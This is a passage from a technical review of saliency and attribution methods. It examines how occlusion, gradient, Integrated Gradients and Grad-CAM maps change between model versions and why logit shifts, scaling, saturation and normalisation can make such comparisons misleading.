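They compute the attributions φ by occlusion instead of gradients. Occlusion replaces one feature with a baseline value and records how much the model's score falls:

φⱼ(x) = f(x) − f(x with feature j set to its baseline)

Both models use the same baseline, the feature's average in the training data (the mean, or the mean and median combined). The score f is for the class that model B predicts, even if model A predicts a different one.

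Two measures link the change in attributions to the change in output, Δf(x) = f_B(x) − f_A(x). Behaviour-Attribution Coupling (BAC) is the correlation, across inputs, between the total size of the attribution change, Σ|Δφⱼ|, and the size of the output change, |Δf|. A high value means that attributions change most on the inputs where outputs change most. Delta Conservation Error (DCE) is the average gap between the sum of the attribution changes and the output change:

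DCE = average of |Σⱼ Δφⱼ(x) − Δf(x)|

Hemmat and Fatemi tested 45 settings, combining five types of classical model, three small datasets and three pairs of versions for each type. The datasets cover breast tumours, wines and handwritten digits, and have 13 to 64 features each. The table shows some of the larger changes.

| Model and change | Dataset | BAC | DCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine, polynomial to radial kernel | Breast tumours | 0.998 | 6.6 |
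| Random forest, fewer features considered per split | Digits | 0.997 | 7.5 |
| Random forest, unlimited depth to depth 5 | Breast tumours | 0.94 | 62.3 |
| Nearest neighbours, 5 to 10 neighbours | Digits | 0.28 | 60.9 |
| Gradient boosting, depth 3 to 5 | Wines | 0.04 | 6.5 |

The near-perfect correlations that the researchers emphasise are not typical. Average BAC was 0.81 for random forests, between 0.39 and 0.44 for support vector machines, nearest neighbours and logistic regression, and 0.17 for gradient boosting.

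Part of the correlation is also built in. Substituting the occlusion formula into the difference gives

Δφⱼ(x) = Δf(x) − Δf(x with feature j set to its baseline)

The output change Δf(x) appears in the attribution change for every feature. Inputs on which the models disagree strongly will therefore tend to have large attribution changes, whichever features caused the disagreement, so a high BAC does not show that the procedure identified those features.

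Hemmat and Fatemi report that five pairs of models with changes they call cosmetic had a DCE of exactly zero and the same ten top features in both versions. The two models in each pair appear to be identical. Three pairs differ only in the algorithm that searches for nearest neighbours, which finds the same neighbours either way. Another changes a random forest's rule for how many of the 13 wine features to consider at each split, from the square root (3.6) to the base-2 logarithm (3.7), and both round down to 3. The fifth switches between two formulas for a support vector machine's kernel width that give the same value on standardised data. The zeros are a useful check that the code reports no difference between identical models, but they do not show that the procedure can tell a harmless change from a harmful one.

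The same kernel-width switch on the wine data has a BAC of 0.956, and the paper lists it among large structural changes. BAC is a correlation, so it ignores absolute size and can be high even when attributions and outputs barely change. Hemmat and Fatemi's rules for classifying updates therefore combine BAC with the size of the attribution change. Under these rules, for example, an update is risky if BAC is below 0.2 and the attribution change is medium or large.

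When DCE is high, they recommend switching to a method that satisfies completeness, such as Integrated Gradients. But the changes in that method's scores sum to Δf(x) − Δf(b), where b is the baseline input. DCE would still equal the size of the difference between the two models' outputs at b, which is zero only if the update left the output there unchanged.

These results do not automatically transfer to gradients in deep networks. Occlusion directly tests a model's reliance on a feature, though only one feature at a time. If two models have the same outputs on the original and occluded inputs, their occlusion scores must be the same. They can still have different gradients, because a gradient measures the slope at a single point. Two of the five model types, random forests and boosted trees, have outputs that stay constant between sudden jumps, so their gradients are zero almost everywhere.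 The subtraction formula and the fixed class and baseline also apply to deep networks, but only tests on those networks can show whether the differences are informative.

### Gradient comparisons in deep networks

One such test uses images in which the informative area is known. *An empirical study of task and feature correlations* (2025) trained a convolutional network on images whose right side contained features useful only for a second task. When the two tasks were unrelated, Integrated Gradients showed the network almost completely ignoring the right side. The study then fine-tuned only the output layer for the second task, and the new maps included features from the right side but kept most of the old ones. This is plausible, since the earlier layers, which extract the features, had not changed. When the two tasks were perfectly correlated, the first network's maps gave more weight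 to the right side, as they should.

A much larger study, *Explanation Stability of Test-Time Adaptation in Computational Pathology* (Bahumanya, Harshith and colleagues, 2026), examined methods that adjust a deployed model to unlabelled images from a new hospital. It compared maps before and after adjustment in 2,958 runs, mainly with Integrated Gradients. Its similarity index averages six measures and equals 1 when a map has not changed.

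One method, Tent, adjusts a network's normalisation layers to make its predictions more confident. Across all networks, it changed AUROC by only 0.001 on average, yet in EfficientNet-B3, a convolutional network, it reduced map similarity to 0.48. The maps also changed more with more steps of Tent, with similarity falling from 0.890 after 1 step to 0.883 after 2, 0.875 after 4 and 0.864 after 8. This decline suggests that the maps reflect how much the model changed, but not that the model now relies on the highlighted tissue.

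The same study found the opposite failure in T3A, which leaves the network unchanged and replaces only the templates used to assign classes at the end. Its maps did not change (similarity 1.000), but AUROC fell by 0.134. A gradient through the unchanged network does not reflect a change in the rule applied to its output. An audit therefore has to compute gradients through the whole updated system and test accuracy even when the maps are unchanged.

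Which model looks most stable can also depend on the choice of map. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, compared the maps of three chest X-ray classifiers before and after fine-tuning. They used only the 2,430 images that all three networks classified correctly both times, so corrected mistakes could not explain the differences. The table shows the average overlap between the regions highlighted before and after, where 1 means identical.

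| Network | LayerCAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

Both methods are related to Grad-CAM. They agree that ResNet50V2's maps changed most but disagree about which network's maps changed least, so an audit that used only LayerCAM would have favoured InceptionV3. Elangovan and Ting conclude that anyone claiming stability should name the method used or show that the claim holds across several methods.

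Changes that show up in saliency maps sometimes show up in accuracy too. Park, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Attribution Preservation in Network Compression for Reliable Network Interpretation*, trained a smaller network to imitate a larger one. On images that each network classified correctly, the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map fell on the object 80% of the time for the large network and 67% for the small one. Mean average precision, a measure of classification performance, also fell from 92% to 77%, so ordinary testing would have revealed a problem without any maps.

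### Following the maps during training

Comparisons need not wait for a finished update. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Reasoning Stabilization Point*, compares a language model's maps from one epoch of fine-tuning to the next. The maps use gradient times input on the word embeddings, for the correct label. Dhayalkar takes absolute values and divides them by their total, so each word gets a share of the attribution. The drift at epoch t is one minus the Spearman correlation between the new shares and the previous ones, averaged over a fixed set P of 500 examples:

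Dₜ = (1/|P|) × Σ [1 − ρ(Eₜ(x), Eₜ₋₁(x))]

Here Eₜ(x) is the list of shares for input x. Gradient scale has no effect on drift, which depends only on ranks.

The Reasoning Stabilization Point is the first epoch at which drift, averaged over that epoch and the next, is no higher than the median drift for the whole run. Dhayalkar fine-tuned two small models on two tasks for five epochs, with three seeds each. Every run reached this point at epoch 3, and accuracy improved by at most about one percentage point afterwards. Dhayalkar takes this as evidence that the models' use of words stabilises early.

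However, the definition always picks epoch 3 as the stabilisation point when drift falls steadily over five epochs. Suppose drift is 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 at epochs 2 to 5. The median is 0.25. The average for epochs 2 and 3 is 0.35, which is above the median, while the average for epochs 3 and 4 equals it. The same happens for any four falling values, because the median of four numbers is the average of the middle two. Epoch 3 would therefore qualify even if the maps were still changing a lot. A fixed threshold or a longer run would make the result more informative.

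A second experiment gives better support for tracking attributions. Dhayalkar added an artificial word to 80% of the training examples, using one word for positive labels and another for negative ones, and left the validation data clean. The share of attribution on the added word peaked near epoch 3, which suggests that the model had learned the shortcut. The problem also showed in validation accuracy, which peaked 1.3 to 4.4 points lower than in the runs without the added words, but an auditor with no clean run for comparison might not have noticed.

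The shortcut showed up in the share of attribution on a word that Dhayalkar already knew to be suspicious. The drift measure did not reveal it, because the stabilisation point was epoch 3 with or without the shortcut. Pfau and colleagues had likewise already suspected ink, and an audit is easiest to interpret when someone has named the feature in advance.

### Old explanations and new models

If a model relies on its features in mostly the same way after an update, explanations of the old model should still work for the new one. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (Ozechi, 2026) tests this on a dataset of card transactions, some of them fraudulent. The models are Isolation Forests, which flag a transaction as unusual if a few random splits of the data separate it from the rest. The attribution method, ExIFFI, uses no gradients and credits each feature for the splits that isolate the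 transaction.

Ozechi trained one model on the earliest 60% of transactions and divided the rest into four successive periods. For each period, he trained an updated model on all the data up to that point. He then took the five features that ExIFFI ranked highest for a transaction, replaced them with their median values from the training data, and measured how much the updated model's anomaly score changed. The table compares this change for the updated model's top five features, the old model's top five, and five random features.

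| Period | Updated model's top five | Old model's top five | Random five | Old as a share of updated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6% | 2.7% | 0.19% | 75% |
| 2 | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0.19% | 72% |
| 3 | 3.9% | 3.0% | 0.19% | 77% |
| 4 | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0.21% | 72% |

The old explanations had about 14 to 16 times the effect of random features, so they still identified features that mattered to the new models. But they had only 72% to 77% of the effect of new explanations. Ozechi recommends generating new explanations after every update if they must describe the current model accurately.

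The gap did not grow over time, so it is doubtful that changes in the data caused it. Isolation Forests choose their splits at random, so two forests trained on the same transactions with different seeds would also have somewhat different explanations. If swapping explanations between two such forests also lost about a quarter of the effect, the gap would reflect ordinary retraining variation.

The design would also suit gradient maps of deep networks. An auditor could cover the pixels that the old map ranks highest, measure how far the new model's output falls, and do the same with the new map's top pixels. If the maps look different but covering either set lowers the output by the same amount, the new model may still rely on much of what the old one did.

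## The case that a model's behaviour does not fix its gradients

Several mathematical results show that two models can behave in the same way and still have different saliency maps, though each result defines "the same" differently. In *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) construct pairs of classifiers that give every input the same label. In *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) also keep every probability the same. In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) change the inputs only by a constant offset and adjust the network to compensate.

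| Construction | What stays the same | Maps that can differ | Maps that must match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and colleagues | The label of every input | Gradients of scores and probabilities | None, except close to the decision boundary |
| Srinivas and Fleuret | Every probability for every input | Logit gradients | Gradients of probabilities, the loss and logit differences |
| Kindermans and colleagues | The output for each input and its shifted copy | Gradient times input, and Integrated Gradients if the baseline does not shift too | Plain gradients |

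### Identical labels, unrelated gradients

A binary classifier can compute a score h(x) and assign the label +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. The score can then vary without changing the label, as long as its sign stays the same.

The proof by Black and colleagues uses this freedom. It starts with any bounded, continuous, piecewise differentiable function g. It adds a constant that makes g positive wherever the original label is +1, and subtracts one that makes g negative wherever the label is −1. Constants do not affect derivatives, so the new classifier has the old labels but the gradients of g, except in a strip along the decision boundary, where the score has to pass through zero without a jump. In that strip, which can be arbitrarily narrow, the proof multiplies the shifted g by a factor that falls to zero at the boundary.

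For a one-dimensional example, let h(x) = x, which has a gradient of 1 everywhere, and let g(x) = sin x. The new score is

ĥ(x) = sin x + 1.1 for x > 0.1

ĥ(x) = sin x − 1.1 for x < −0.1

When x is within 0.1 of zero, the formula for its side of zero is multiplied by 10|x|. Both classifiers label positive numbers +1 and negative numbers −1, but the gradient of ĥ is cos x when x is more than 0.1 from zero. At x = 3 the gradient is −0.99, which suggests that a higher x counts against the label +1, even though only positive numbers receive that label.

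With two features, a saliency map can highlight the wrong one. Let h = x₁ and g = sin x₂. The label still depends only on x₁, but outside the strip the gradient of the new score is (0, cos x₂), so the map would highlight only x₂.

This map correctly shows that the score varies with x₂, and the model's confidence varies too. If a sigmoid (the two-class form of softmax) converts scores to probabilities, the original one-dimensional model gives the label +1 a probability of 0.95 at x = 3, and the new one gives it 0.78. Someone who compared probabilities as well as labels would notice the change.

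Black and colleagues argue that models with identical predictions probably have similar loss, so models of similar quality may have arbitrarily different gradients. Identical labels do not guarantee similar loss, because loss depends on the probabilities. But the proof works with any sufficiently large constant. Replacing 1.1 with 11 puts every probability outside the strip within 0.00005 of 0 or 1, while the gradient of the score is still cos x. Two very confident classifiers can therefore have nearly the same probabilities and loss but unrelated gradients. Using gradients of the probability instead gives the same map after normalisation, because in a binary classifier they equal the score's gradient times p(1 − p).

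Integrated Gradients can do better if its baseline is on the other side of the boundary from the input. In the two-feature example with the constant 1.1 and a very narrow strip, the input (1, 1) and baseline (−1, −1) give x₁ a score of about 2.2 and x₂ a score of about 1.7. If the baseline is on the same side as the input and the path stays outside the strip, x₁ again scores zero.

### Adding the same function to every logit

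Srinivas and Fleuret add one function g(x) to the logits of all classes. If Sₖ is the original logit of class k, the new one is Sₖ + g, and softmax gives

e^(Sₖ + g) / Σⱼ e^(Sⱼ + g) = (e^g × e^Sₖ) / (e^g × Σⱼ e^Sⱼ) = pₖ

Adding the same function g(x) to every logit Sₖ multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by e^g. This factor cancels, so the probabilities, labels and loss stay the same. But the gradient of each logit changes from ∂Sₖ/∂x to ∂Sₖ/∂x + ∂g/∂x. Since g can be any differentiable function, the gradient of a chosen logit can take almost any form.

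Suppose a model with three features has the logits S₁ = 2x₁ and S₂ = x₂. The gradient of S₁ is (2, 0, 0). Adding 5x₃ − 2x₁ to both logits changes this gradient to (0, 0, 5). The new map highlights only x₃, which does not affect any probability, and gives x₁ a value of zero, although x₁ affects both probabilities.

The difference between the logits is 2x₁ − x₂ in both models, with gradient (2, −1, 0), because g cancels in the subtraction. The probability gradients don't change either. Each depends on the class's logit gradient minus the probability-weighted average of all the logit gradients, and the shift adds ∂g/∂x to both terms, so it cancels. The loss gradient is unchanged for the same reason.

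Grad-CAM works similarly. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves that, before Grad-CAM removes negative values, a map based on the probability of class k is a weighted sum of differences between logit maps:

probability map for k = pₖ × Σⱼ pⱼ × (logit map for k − logit map for j)

Any part that all the logit maps share cancels out of the probability maps. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, shifted all the logits of a standard image classifier equally. This drastically changed the logit-based Grad-CAM maps but left the probability-based maps unchanged.

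This matters for common practice because Simonyan et al. and Selvaraju et al. both used logits. In the doctor and nurse example, an image region that raises both logits equally could appear in the map for "doctor" without helping the model tell doctors from nurses. Taking the gradient of the doctor logit minus the nurse logit would remove that region from the map.

In *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023), Lerma and Lucas generally recommend taking gradients of probabilities rather than logits. They make an exception for methods such as Grad-CAM, because probability gradients almost vanish when a model is very confident. The difference between two logits avoids this problem and cancels any shift common to all the logits, but with many classes the researcher must choose one rival class and use it for both models. Another option is to subtract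 the average of all the logits from each one, which also cancels a common shift. *Z-Loss Backward Geometry in Dense Output Heads and Sparse Routers* (2026) proves that centring the output weights, which has the same effect as this subtraction, leaves the probabilities and loss unchanged.

### What logit gradients may describe instead

If training leaves logit gradients so free, it is surprising that the maps of ordinary models often look meaningful. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that the logits also describe how common different images are. A classifier's logits define a joint probability density over images x and classes k:

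p(x, k) = e^Sₖ(x) / Z

where Z is a constant that makes the total 1. Applying Bayes' rule to this density gives back the usual softmax probabilities. Within one class, the logarithm of the density equals Sₖ(x) plus a constant, so

∂Sₖ/∂x = ∂ log p(x | k)/∂x

On this reading, a logit gradient points towards images more typical of the class, whether or not the change helps distinguish that class from others. For example, grass might be typical of pictures of both cows and sheep. Adding g to every logit changes how probable each image is under the model, but not the relative probabilities of the classes.

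To test this idea, Srinivas and Fleuret trained versions of an image classifier on CIFAR-100 with different penalties. One version used score matching, which brings the implicit density closer to that of real images. Another used anti-score-matching, which does the opposite, and a third penalised large gradients. They then generated images by following each model's logit gradients from random starting points, and measured how often a separate classifier recognised the intended class.

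| Training | Test accuracy | Generated images recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78.0% | 59.5% |
| Score matching | 72.2% | 72.8% |
| Gradient penalty | 76.6% | 80.1% |
| Anti-score-matching | 74.9% | 16.4% |

They also replaced the pixels that each map ranked least important with the image's mean value. Accuracy held up best with the maps from the score-matched and gradient-penalty models, and worst with those from the anti-score-matched model. This was true even when they used all four sets of maps to choose which pixels to replace in the standard model's inputs. The maps from the score-matched and gradient-penalty models were therefore better than the standard model's own maps at identifying pixels it could do without.

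In a before-and-after comparison, a map may therefore become clearer or noisier because an update changed the model's implicit density. The experiment does not isolate this cause, because the models' accuracies differ by up to six points, so their probabilities must differ too. Srinivas and Fleuret still advise against using logit gradients to interpret classifiers, unless there is no alternative and the model was trained with score matching or a gradient penalty.

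The density reading may describe standard classifiers only loosely. In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) later compared classifiers' gradients with the density gradients estimated by a diffusion model, a type of image generator. The gradients of standard classifiers looked quite different from the diffusion model's. The similarity was greatest for classifiers with a moderate amount of training to resist small changes in the input.

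### Shifting the inputs

Kindermans and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits in images with pixel values between 0 and 1. They then made a second network for the same images with 1 subtracted from every pixel. If a first-layer neuron computes w·x + b and the inputs shift by m, changing its bias to b − w·m cancels the shift. The two networks differ only in these biases, and both have an accuracy of 98.3%.

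The two models have identical plain gradients but different gradient-times-input scores. For the earlier linear model f(x) = 3x₁ + x₂, the scores at the input (1, 4) were (3, 4), which add up to the output of 7. After subtracting 1 from both features, the input is (0, 3) and the compensated model is 3x₁ + x₂ + 4. The output is still 7 and the gradient is still (3, 1), but the scores are now (0, 3). The remaining 4 comes from the bias, which receives no score.

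Integrated Gradients gave different maps with an all-zero baseline and identical maps with a black image as the baseline. Zero means black in the first encoding and white in the second, so the all-zero baseline is a different picture in each. Adding a chequered pattern to every picture made the maps differ with both baselines. Adding the pattern to the baseline as well would fix this, because it would leave unchanged the difference between input and baseline and the gradients along the line between them. SmoothGrad has the same strengths and weaknesses as the method it averages.

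An update could easily include such a change, for example if a developer starts subtracting the average pixel value from each image. This is a reason to check the preprocessing and adjust the baseline to match before comparing maps, but not an argument against plain gradients.

### The reply from implementation invariance

Defenders of gradient maps can point out that gradients satisfy implementation invariance, meaning that functionally equivalent networks always get identical maps. Sundararajan and colleagues call two networks functionally equivalent if their outputs are equal for all inputs, however different their internal structure. Gradients are the same for such networks because a derivative depends only on the function, so the chain rule gives the same result whatever the intermediate steps.

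They illustrate this with two small networks:

ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The inner parts differ when x₁ is below 1, but both outputs are then zero, so the networks are equivalent. At the input (3, 1), both networks output 1 and have a gradient of (1, −1). Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gives both networks the scores (1.5, −0.5). DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, two methods that pass scores backwards through the layers by their own rules, give the two networks different maps. SmoothGrad gives equivalent networks the same map, as Lundstrom and Razaviyayn note.

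The guarantee does not cover Grad-CAM, which uses the feature maps of a hidden layer. Applying the input shift to that layer instead, by adding a constant to one feature map and correcting the next layer's bias, would leave the output unchanged but could alter the Grad-CAM map.

Different gradients of the same output therefore prove that the two models compute different functions. The other constructions are consistent with this, because the classifiers of Black and colleagues share labels but not scores, and those of Srinivas and Fleuret share probabilities but not logits. Kindermans and colleagues write that gradient methods would fail for networks with different weights even if their predictions were identical for every input. For plain gradients, that can be true only if the "predictions" contain less information than the output being differentiated.

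Two functions may differ very little and still have very different gradients. Srinivas and Fleuret show this by adding a high-frequency, low-amplitude wave to the loss. For example, adding 0.001 × sin(10,000x) changes the loss by at most 0.001 but changes its slope by up to 10. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, would largely remove the wave's effect if the noise were much wider than the wavelength, but it would not remove the effect of a smooth shift in the logits.

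### How much this matters for trained models

These constructions show that two models can behave the same way and have different maps, but not that ordinary training produces such pairs, since people don't normally train classifiers to follow a sine wave. Black and colleagues also found inconsistent maps among models trained with different seeds, but those models did not assign identical labels, so differences in behaviour could explain the differences in their maps.

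Some evidence suggests that training does not fix the common level of the logits. *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (2023) reports that the logits drifted to very negative values in models trained at high learning rates without weight decay (a penalty that shrinks the weights). Adding a separate penalty that kept the softmax denominator near 1 prevented this. Such a drift would affect saliency maps only if its size varied with the input, because a constant has no gradient.

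*The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) describes an output layer in which this can happen. The logit of word k is eₖ·h, where h is the model's final hidden state and eₖ is that word's vector. The average logit is therefore μ·h, where μ is the average word vector. Since h depends on the input, the average logit does too, unless μ is zero.

Training also limits this shift. The derivative of the loss with respect to eₖ is (pₖ − tₖ)h, where tₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. These derivatives sum to zero over all classes, so plain gradient descent never moves μ from its random starting value, and weight decay shrinks it. Optimisers that rescale each weight's update separately, such as Adam, can move μ. The shift in an ordinary classifier is therefore probably far from arbitrary, but it may depend partly on the random seed. Lerma and Lucas suggest that two training runs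 could produce the same probabilities with very different logit gradients, but they give no example from ordinary training.

A more serious problem is that gradients also measure sensitivity to changes that never occur in real images. In *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) generated digits with 1,024 pixels that could vary in only 10 independent ways. They trained a network to over 99% accuracy and found that, on average, the fraction of its gradient's length along these 10 directions was 0.31, compared with about 0.1 for a random vector. Because squared lengths add, roughly nine-tenths of the gradient's squared length lay in directions in which the test images could not vary. Training the network to resist adversarial changes to its inputs raised the fraction from 0.31 to 0.68.

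Bordt and colleagues also prove that a classifier with no test errors can have gradients entirely within the realistic directions for almost half of its inputs and entirely outside them for almost half. Unlike the classifiers above, this one is a kind that standard training can reach, at least in very wide two-layer networks. Developers can also deliberately train a model to produce misleading maps, which matters when an auditor must rely on a model supplied by someone else.

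Behaviour still fixes part of the gradient. If two models give the same probabilities for all realistic images, their probability gradients must agree along every direction that keeps the image realistic. A researcher could therefore project both gradients onto those directions before comparing them, and any remaining difference would mean that the models treat realistic images differently. These directions are hard to find. Bordt and colleagues estimated them with autoencoders, networks that compress and reconstruct images, but had to use simplified versions of real datasets.

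## Why saliency magnitudes depend on gradient scale, and what normalising does

Two versions of a classifier can make the same decisions and rank the features in the same order even if one has gradients ten times as large as the other's. The simplest cause is a change in the scale of the logits. Multiplying all the logits by the same positive constant keeps the highest logit highest, so no decision changes. The gradients do change, and how they change depends on whether the map uses a logit, a probability or the loss.

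### Multiplying every logit by a constant

Take a binary classifier with a single logit z, which predicts the positive class when z is above zero. Its probability for that class is p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Differentiating gives

dp/dz = e^(−z)/(1 + e^(−z))² = p(1 − p)

so the probability's gradient is p(1 − p) times the logit's. If the correct label is positive, the loss is −log p, and its gradient is −(1 − p) times the logit's. Now multiply z by c and write p_c for the new probability. The three gradients become

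logit: c × ∂z/∂x

probability: c × p_c(1 − p_c) × ∂z/∂x

loss: −c × (1 − p_c) × ∂z/∂x

The logit gradient grows in proportion to c. When the model is already confident and correct, the other two gradients shrink as c increases, because 1 − p_c falls roughly as e^(−cz), which more than offsets the growth in c.

Suppose z = 2x₁ + x₂ and the input is (1, 1). The logit is 3, the probability p is 0.953 and p(1 − p) is 0.045, so the gradient of the probability with respect to x₁ is 2 × 0.045 = 0.090. Doubling both weights raises the logit to 6 and the probability to 0.998, but lowers this gradient to 0.0099. The table also includes a third model, whose weights are a hundredth of the original weights. All three models make the same decision for every input. The last column gives the fall in probability when x₁ is set to zero.

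| Weights | Probability | Logit gradient | Probability gradient | Loss gradient | Fall if x₁ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 0.953 | (2, 1) | (0.090, 0.045) | (−0.095, −0.047) | 0.222 |
| (4, 2) | 0.998 | (4, 2) | (0.0099, 0.0049) | (−0.0099, −0.0049) | 0.117 |
| (0.02, 0.01) | 0.507 | (0.02, 0.01) | (0.0050, 0.0025) | (−0.0099, −0.0049) | 0.005 |

Doubling the weights doubled the model's sensitivity to the first feature as measured by the logit gradient, but cut it by almost nine-tenths as measured by the probability gradient. The loss gradients of the second and third models agree to two significant figures, although one model's confidence is very high and the other's is close to chance. A faint loss map can therefore mean either that the model is very confident or that its output hardly changes with the input.

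Loss gradients also depend on whether the model is right. Suppose unlearning subtracts 6 from the original logit and leaves the weights at (2, 1). The logit at (1, 1) is now −3, and the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.047. The first feature's loss gradient grows from 0.095 to 1.9 in absolute value, so the loss map becomes twenty times brighter because the model now gets the image wrong. The logit and probability gradients stay the same.

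With three or more classes, scaling the logits can change a map's pattern as well as its size, and normalising the finished map cannot undo the change in pattern. The gradient of a class's probability combines the differences between that class's logit gradient and each rival's, weighted by the rivals' probabilities. Suppose a model labels a picture "cat" and its logit for "dog" is 1 higher than its logit for "fox". The dog comparison then has e¹ ≈ 2.7 times the weight of the fox comparison. Doubling the logits raises this ratio to e² ≈ 7.4, so the map shifts towards whatever separates cats from dogs.

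Scafarto, Posocco and Bonnefoy (2022), in *Calibrate to Interpret*, compared saliency maps from image classifiers before and after temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by a constant T so that the model's confidence better matches its accuracy. This does not change the model's decisions, but the maps still differed after the researchers rescaled each to the same range. The differences were larger for methods that alter parts of the image than for plain gradients or Integrated Gradients. In a test that removed the highest-scoring pixels first, the gradient methods performed about as well before and after temperature scaling, so the changes in their maps had little practical effect.

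### What changes the scale in practice

Longer training can scale up the logits. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) proves that if a classifier labels every training example correctly, multiplying its logits by any constant above 1 lowers its loss. Training can therefore keep lowering the loss without changing any decision. For logistic regression on data that a linear boundary can separate, *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) shows that the weights grow without limit while their direction converges. The logit gradient in this model is the weight vector, so the saliency map's pattern converges while its overall magnitude keeps growing.

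Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, found something similar in small neural networks that learned modular arithmetic without weight decay. Once the networks had fitted the training data, their weight updates mostly scaled up the logits. Scaling up the logits lowers the loss less when a model still makes training errors, because it also raises the loss on the model's confident mistakes.

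Optimiser settings help determine where the growth stops. In *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026) show that, with weight decay, a model's margin should level off near log(1/ε), where ε is a small constant that the Adam optimiser adds to a denominator. The margin is the correct class's logit minus the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the other logits. The margins of a small transformer trained on modular addition levelled off where predicted. Lowering ε from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻¹² raises the predicted margin from 18.4 to 27.6, so a setting unrelated to which features matter could enlarge the logits by about half.

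Developers can also change the scale after training. *Why Uncertainty Calibration Matters for Reliable Perturbation-based Explanations* (2025) describes temperature scaling as the most widely used way to recalibrate a trained model. If an update applies it with T = 2, every logit gradient halves. Training itself has a far larger effect. Cheng and colleagues measured a rise in gradient norms from about 10⁻⁴ to 10³.

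Gradients also depend on the units of the input. If a developer changes the pixel range from 0–1 to 0–255 and adjusts the first layer to compensate, every gradient becomes 255 times smaller. If only some features change units, the pattern of the map changes as well. Take the model 2x₁ + x₂ at the input (1, 1). Expressing the first feature in units a hundredth of the size changes its value from 1 to 100 and its weight from 2 to 0.02. The plain gradient goes from (2, 1) to (0.02, 1), which reverses the ranking even though the model's output for the same object is unchanged. Gradient times input stays at (2, 1) because the two changes cancel. However, it is affected by the constant offset that Kindermans and colleagues added to their images, which leaves the plain gradient unchanged.

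### Saturation

The factor p(1 − p) approaches zero as confidence rises, which is a form of saturation. Rounding can make the gradient exactly zero. According to Barron and colleagues, in 32-bit arithmetic, standard software rounds the derivative of the loss with respect to the correct class's logit to zero once the margin exceeds 16.6. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, this happens at a margin of 5.5, or a confidence of about 99.6%.

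The derivatives for the other classes' logits remain nonzero, so a loss map computed this way would omit the features that support the correct class and show only those that affect the other classes. Researchers can avoid this by computing maps in higher precision or with Barron and colleagues' corrected formula.

Research on adversarial attacks, which search for small input changes that alter a model's decision, shows that such zeros can mislead. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tested a model whose loss gradient was zero at almost every input coordinate. The model looked robust because an attack that followed the gradient made little progress. Dividing the logits by a constant left the model's decisions unchanged but restored the gradients, and the same attack then succeeded much more often. The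 gradient had been zero because of the size of the logits, even though the model was sensitive to the pixels.

Logits can saturate as well. Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, followed the logit of an image's class along the line from a plain grey baseline to the image. In their example, the logit rose mostly in the first third of the line and then stayed nearly constant. Integrated Gradients averages gradients over the whole line, and the part where the output changes should dominate that average.

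To check, the researchers split the line at the point where the output had made 90% of its total change. By completeness, scores from the first part sum to 90% of the change and those from the second part to 10%. Yet the second part's scores were larger in magnitude. Across 2,500 images, their L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares) was on average 2.5 times the first part's for the Inception-v3 network and between 1.7 and 1.8 times for two others. Their sum can still be small because the positive and negative scores mostly cancel.

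The second part of the line also produced worse maps. Miglani and colleagues removed pixels in order of score, once starting from the highest and once from the lowest, and plotted how the output fell each time. A larger area between the two curves means a better ranking. For Inception-v3, the area was 0.28 for the first part's map, 0.16 for the second part's and 0.25 for the full map. An update that makes the logit level off earlier on the line would lengthen the saturated stretch, and might change an Integrated Gradients map mainly by adding noise. Plotting both models' outputs along the line would show whether the logit levels off earlier after the update. Computing the split maps for both models would show whether their maps still differ in the part where the output changes.

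### Dividing out the scale

Researchers usually deal with arbitrary scale by normalising each map. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), a benchmark of attribution methods, takes absolute values and then applies min-max scaling, which subtracts the lowest score and divides by the range so that every map runs from 0 to 1. Mahlau and Nolde (2022), in *Fidelity of Ensemble Aggregation for Saliency Map Explanations using Bayesian Optimization Techniques*, compare this with dividing by the L1 norm (the sum of absolute scores) and by the L2 norm. They point out that min-max scaling uses only the highest and lowest scores, whereas the norms use the score of every pixel.

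The difference matters when a map contains outliers. For example, two maps of 1,000 pixels might score 1 everywhere, except for one pixel that scores 100 in the second map. Dividing each map by its maximum makes the other 999 pixels score 99% lower in the second map than in the first. Dividing by the L2 norm makes them score 70% lower, and dividing by the L1 norm only 9% lower. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that SmoothGrad clips scores at the 99th percentile because a single extreme pixel could otherwise leave the rest of the map almost blank.

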